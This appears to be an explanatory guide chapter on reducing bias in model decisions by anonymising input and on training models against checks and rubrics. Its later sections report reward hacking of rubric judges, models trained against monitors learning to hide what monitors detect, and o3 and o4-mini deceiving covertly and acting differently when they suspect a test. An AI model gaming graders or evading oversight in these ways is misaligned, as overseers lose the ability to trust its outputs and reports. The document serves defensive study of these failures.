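A scaffold can delete the applicant's name before the model reads the application, rather than measure the name's effect. Anonymous marking and orchestra auditions behind a screen take the same approach, but the evidence for it in human selection is mixed.

The best-known study, *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000) by the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse, reported that screens raised women's chances of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%. Goldin and Rouse also acknowledged that some estimates were imprecise and that one effect went in the opposite direction. Critics such as the statistician Andrew Gelman have argued that the data are too noisy to support the 50% figure.

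*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports a French experiment in which removing names from résumés made employers less likely to interview minority applicants. The employers had volunteered to take part and may already have been making allowances for these applicants, which they couldn't do without the names.

The same could happen with models. Removing names from applications screened by Llama-3.1-8B would presumably end its three-point preference for Black applicants. That may be fairer, but it would lower their callback rate, even if the company expected to raise it.

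Removing a name also doesn't remove the details that go with it. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recalls a recruiting tool at Amazon that learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". Suppose half of all applicants are women, and a mention of a women's sports team appears in 20% of women's résumés and 1% of men's. A résumé that mentions one then belongs to a woman with probability

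0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95%

Weaker clues can add up to the same result. If a résumé contains three unrelated details, each twice as common among women as among men, the odds that it belongs to a woman are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* also cites a study of nine open models in which applicants' identities leaked from the prose of anonymised résumés.

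A developer can check for such leaks by training a classifier to predict the group from the edited applications. If the classifier does much better than chance, the text still contains cues. She can then delete more, but some revealing details are also qualifications. A nursing degree, for example, suggests that an applicant is a woman and is essential for a nursing job. The developer should also store the group information separately, where the model can't access it, because she will need it to compare selection rates between groups later.

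### Leaving the decision to a fixed rule

The scaffold can also treat the decision like an executed checklist, where the model only extracts facts, such as years of experience and required certificates, and a program applies the rule without ever receiving the name. When nothing relevant separates Ben and Julia, the program could assign the workshops at random. About half of such assignments would then fit the stereotype, whatever the model associates with the names.

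But as with a checklist, any bias in the model's entries carries over to the result. If the model rates applicants' experience from 1 to 5, an average difference of 0.047 points could mean that about one application in 21 receives an extra point. If the program shortlists everyone rated 4 or higher, that point changes the decision only when it raises an applicant from 3 to 4, so the developer should run paired audits on applications near the cutoff. Facts that a program can verify, such as whether a certificate is valid, leave less room for bias than ratings do.

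The rule itself can also disadvantage a group. A requirement of five years of unbroken employment would exclude many mothers, even if the model extracted every date correctly. But the company can read this rule, calculate how many women and men it would have rejected in past years, and compare that with the effect of requiring five years in total.

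## Training a model on the verdicts of its checks

Filters, fixed rules and audits don't change the model, so it keeps producing the same bad outputs. A developer can also use a check's verdicts to train the model to produce fewer of them. But a model that has learned to pass a check can still produce outputs that are bad in ways the check misses.

### From a verdict to a change in the model

Suppose the hospital's assistant keeps suggesting diagnoses in letters that should only ask a patient to repeat a blood test. Training on a check's verdicts works like this:

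1. The model writes several different drafts of the same letter.
2. The check scores each draft, for example by the share of rubric items it meets.
3. A training program adjusts the network so that the better drafts become more probable and the worse ones less.
4. The program repeats this for thousands of other letters.

This is reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common version, the adjustment depends on how a draft compares with the others for the same prompt:

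A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

Here R_i is the reward of draft i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If four drafts score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the values of A are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, so training most strongly favours the first draft and most strongly discourages the last. If all four drafts get the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of outputs instead. The check picks the better output in each pair, and training makes it more probable relative to the other.

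Both methods change the model's outputs, which remain automatic. A person forms a habit in a similar way, by practising a response until it comes without effort.

### Checklists as a training signal

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes training on checklists written for each instruction. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real chats. For each instruction, small models wrote answers of varying quality, and the larger Qwen2.5-72B listed the ways an answer could fail and weighted each item by importance.

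The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two answers to each instruction. The larger model scored each answer on every checklist item 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could test an item, such as whether a certain word appears, the program's result counted too. The answer with the higher weighted total became the preferred one for DPO.

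The table compares this with other training signals. A reward model is trained to give an answer a single score for quality. The first three benchmarks measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. The last two measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's in general conversation.

| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
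| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only checklists improved all five scores. The paper's title slightly overstates their advantage, since the Skywork reward model did better than checklists on both conversation benchmarks. But training on the same judge's verdicts without a checklist lowered every score, so splitting the judgement into items clearly helped. In one example, a user asked for "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points to both a good translation and a garbled mix of languages. With a checklist, it gave them 95 and 0.

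Skywork was also better than the checklists at picking the better of two answers on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. It scored 89.9 against 80.7 on difficult chats and 93.0 against 71.4 on safety. A judge's accuracy on test pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will learn from it. The checklists' low safety score means that checklists of this kind can't replace safety training.

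The method takes a lot of computation, with grading taking about four days on eight high-end processors. In early experiments, some models learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer. In response, the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly.

### Training a model to follow an edited checklist

Somov and colleagues edited models' checklists to see whether the answers changed to match. They also used DPO to train two models on such edits. In each training pair, the preferred answer followed the edited checklist and the rejected answer kept the original result. The table gives percentages before and after training, with their stricter measure of faithfulness in the last column.

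| Model and task | Right answers | Fits own checklist | Fits before and after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry grading | 30 → 30 | 63 → 86 | 52 → 73 |
| Qwen3-8B, fact-checking | 63 → 92 | 72 → 93 | 31 → 29 |
| Qwen3-8B, table queries | 46 → 79 | 28 → 33 | 19 → 26 |
| Qwen3-8B, program traces | 46 → 59 | 55 → 60 | 30 → 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chemistry grading | 17 → 34 | 35 → 31 | 27 → 29 |
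| Llama-3.1-8B, fact-checking | 72 → 71 | 51 → 50 | 26 → 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, table queries | 46 → 76 | 20 → 22 | 17 → 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, program traces | 24 → 49 | 32 → 41 | 22 → 34 |

Faithfulness improved most in chemistry grading. After training, Qwen3-8B followed a corrected rubric far more often, which is what a teacher needs. Its own grades did not become more accurate, presumably because it still marked many rubric items wrongly.

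In fact-checking, the same model became much more accurate, and its consistency with its own checklist rose from 72% to 93%, but it ignored edits to the checklist as often as before. Before training, 43% of the answers that fitted the original checklist survived an edit, and afterwards only 31% did. A developer who looked only at unedited checklists would have concluded that the model had learned to rely on them.

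*LIFT* (2025) proposes training on a different measure of faithfulness. The method replaces a step in the model's reasoning with a false statement and measures how much the probability of the original answer falls. A large fall shows that the answer depends on the step, but it does not show that the new answer follows from the changed step.

### What is left for the check to catch

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, 80 good and 20 bad. The check accepts all 80 good ones, rejects 18 of the bad ones and misses the other 2. The developer then trains the model until it produces only outputs like the 82 that the check accepted, in the same proportions.

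| Per 100 outputs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good, accepted | 80 | 97.6 |
| Bad, accepted | 2 | 2.4 |
| Bad, rejected | 18 | 0 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 100% |

Training raises the share of good outputs from 80% to 80/82, or about 97.6%. But if the check was already filtering outputs, users were already getting this mix, because they received only the 82 that passed. In that case, training avoids the 18 rejections and the retries that followed.

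After training, however, the verdict no longer provides any information about these outputs. Before training, a rejection meant that the output was bad. Now the check passes every output, including the 2.4% that are bad, so the perfect pass rate is not a sign of safety. The check may still be worth running, since it could catch old kinds of failure that return when users' requests change.

Real training can turn out better than this. If the hospital's model learns from its rejected letters to copy every dose from the patient's file, it may also stop making dosage errors that the check would have missed. Training can also turn out worse, because reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highest, including programs that exploit flaws in the tests that determine the reward.

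### Rising scores and falling quality

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how this happens with rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge that set the reward. A panel of three frontier models graded the same answers for evaluation only.

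Judged by the panel's majority, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all rubric items in medicine and 19.8% in science at the start of training. The stronger judge wrongly credited about 5% in each field. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the items that the training judge had just begun to credit and counted how many the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the model's apparent gains late in training were credit for things its answers didn't contain.

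Some of that rise might be because the items still unmet late in training are harder to judge. But the same would apply to the stronger judge, and its share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

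The judges mostly made three kinds of mistake. They gave credit when an answer met only part of an item, when they inferred a point that the answer never stated, or when the answer only touched on the right topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

Using a better judge can't fix a poor rubric either. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. No rubric item in these datasets deducted points, so a longer answer with more claims could gain points with little risk of losing any.

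*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) found the same divergence in Qwen3-8B, again with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. The model's reward on the training tasks reached about 98%. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, also graded the model's answers to questions from other benchmarks. On medical questions, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Strictness alone can't explain these declines, because a stricter judge would have given lower scores throughout.

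### Making rubrics harder to exploit

One weakness of rubric scores, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out, is that they are usually sums. Suppose the rubric for a hospital letter gives 4 points for the right dose and 2 points each for greeting the patient, using plain language, naming the clinic and giving a phone number. A letter with the wrong dose can earn 8 of 12 points, while one with the right dose and only a greeting earns 6, so training would favour the dangerous letter. The developer can avoid this by giving points for a group of items only if the letter meets all of them, including the dose.

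Yang and colleagues randomly left out 30% to 50% of the rubric's items at each training step, so that no single trick would earn points every time. All answers to the same prompt were scored on the same items, which kept their scores comparable. With about half the items left out, Sonnet's average score late in training was 57.4% on science questions and 30.1% on medical ones, compared with 50.4% and 28.2% with the full rubric.

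Rubrics often contain near-duplicate items, which weaken this method. If three items reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three are absent in only 12.5% of steps. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested leaving out similar items together, which improved the results further.

Random omission slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 for the full rubric. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given 67.5%, better than either method achieved late in training. However, a developer can find that peak only with a judge that doesn't supply the reward.

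*MetaRubric* (2026) instead revises the rubric during training in response to the model's errors. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such rubrics adapt only to behaviour the model has already produced, and proposes looking for exploitable defects before training begins.

### Keeping the working text from graders

Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide what the monitor is meant to detect. For reasoning models, developers worry most about the working text, or chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, but that researchers fear changes in training could make the text less informative.

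In guidelines published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI recommends preventing automated graders from reading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The graders can still judge a model's actions and penalise it for exploiting a test environment. OpenAI also recommends live monitoring that alerts a person and can pause a training run. The guidelines don't cover the use of models after training.

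Companies can break such a rule by accident. OpenAI disclosed that graders had scored chains of thought during some of the training of its recent models, and presented evidence that this had done no damage. Redwood Research, an outside organization, assessed that evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

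Hiding the chain of thought from graders removes only the direct pressure on it. When an answer earns a high reward, training usually reinforces everything the model wrote to reach it, including the chain of thought. Developers therefore have to keep measuring how much the chain of thought reveals. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company does this during training and before deployment.

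### Holding some checks out of training

A check that isn't used in training stays useful because training hasn't selected for outputs that pass it. In the example with 100 outputs, suppose a second check catches one of the two bad outputs the first misses. The developer can train on both checks, or train on the first and use the second only as a filter.

If she trains on both checks, the model reproduces 80 good outputs for every bad one, so about 1.2% of its outputs are bad and neither check flags anything. If she holds the second check out, it rejects about 1.2% of outputs and lets through another 1.2% that are bad. Users receive nearly the same mix either way. Holding the check out means rejecting about one output in a hundred, but from those rejections she can see that the model still makes these mistakes and whether they are becoming more common.

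Checks that are too slow or expensive to run on every training output, such as human audits or a judge that costs 20 times as much, are natural candidates to hold out of training. The held-out check should also apply a different criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of judges could expose GPT-4o-mini's mistakes while using the same rubric, but it had to work without the rubric to expose the rubric's faults.

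Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled answers y, and compared how probable the model finds those answers with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of [log p(y | question) − log p(y | question and rubric)]

Δ is a per-token average. It is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with the rubric in its prompt. In all four training runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could have used it to decide roughly when to stop training. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

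Even a held-out check loses value if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the model passes. As with retries in a generate-and-test loop, each new version gives a bad model another chance to pass.

The model may also recognise the check. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two models to reason about rules against covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that the training also made the models mention more explicitly that they might be in a test. When the researchers removed these remarks from the chain of thought, covert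 actions increased, so the models may behave worse when nothing suggests a test.

The improvement also did not last. When the researchers then trained a model for performance alone, its deceptive actions increased again. A developer therefore has to repeat the held-out checks after every later round of training, even one unrelated to safety.
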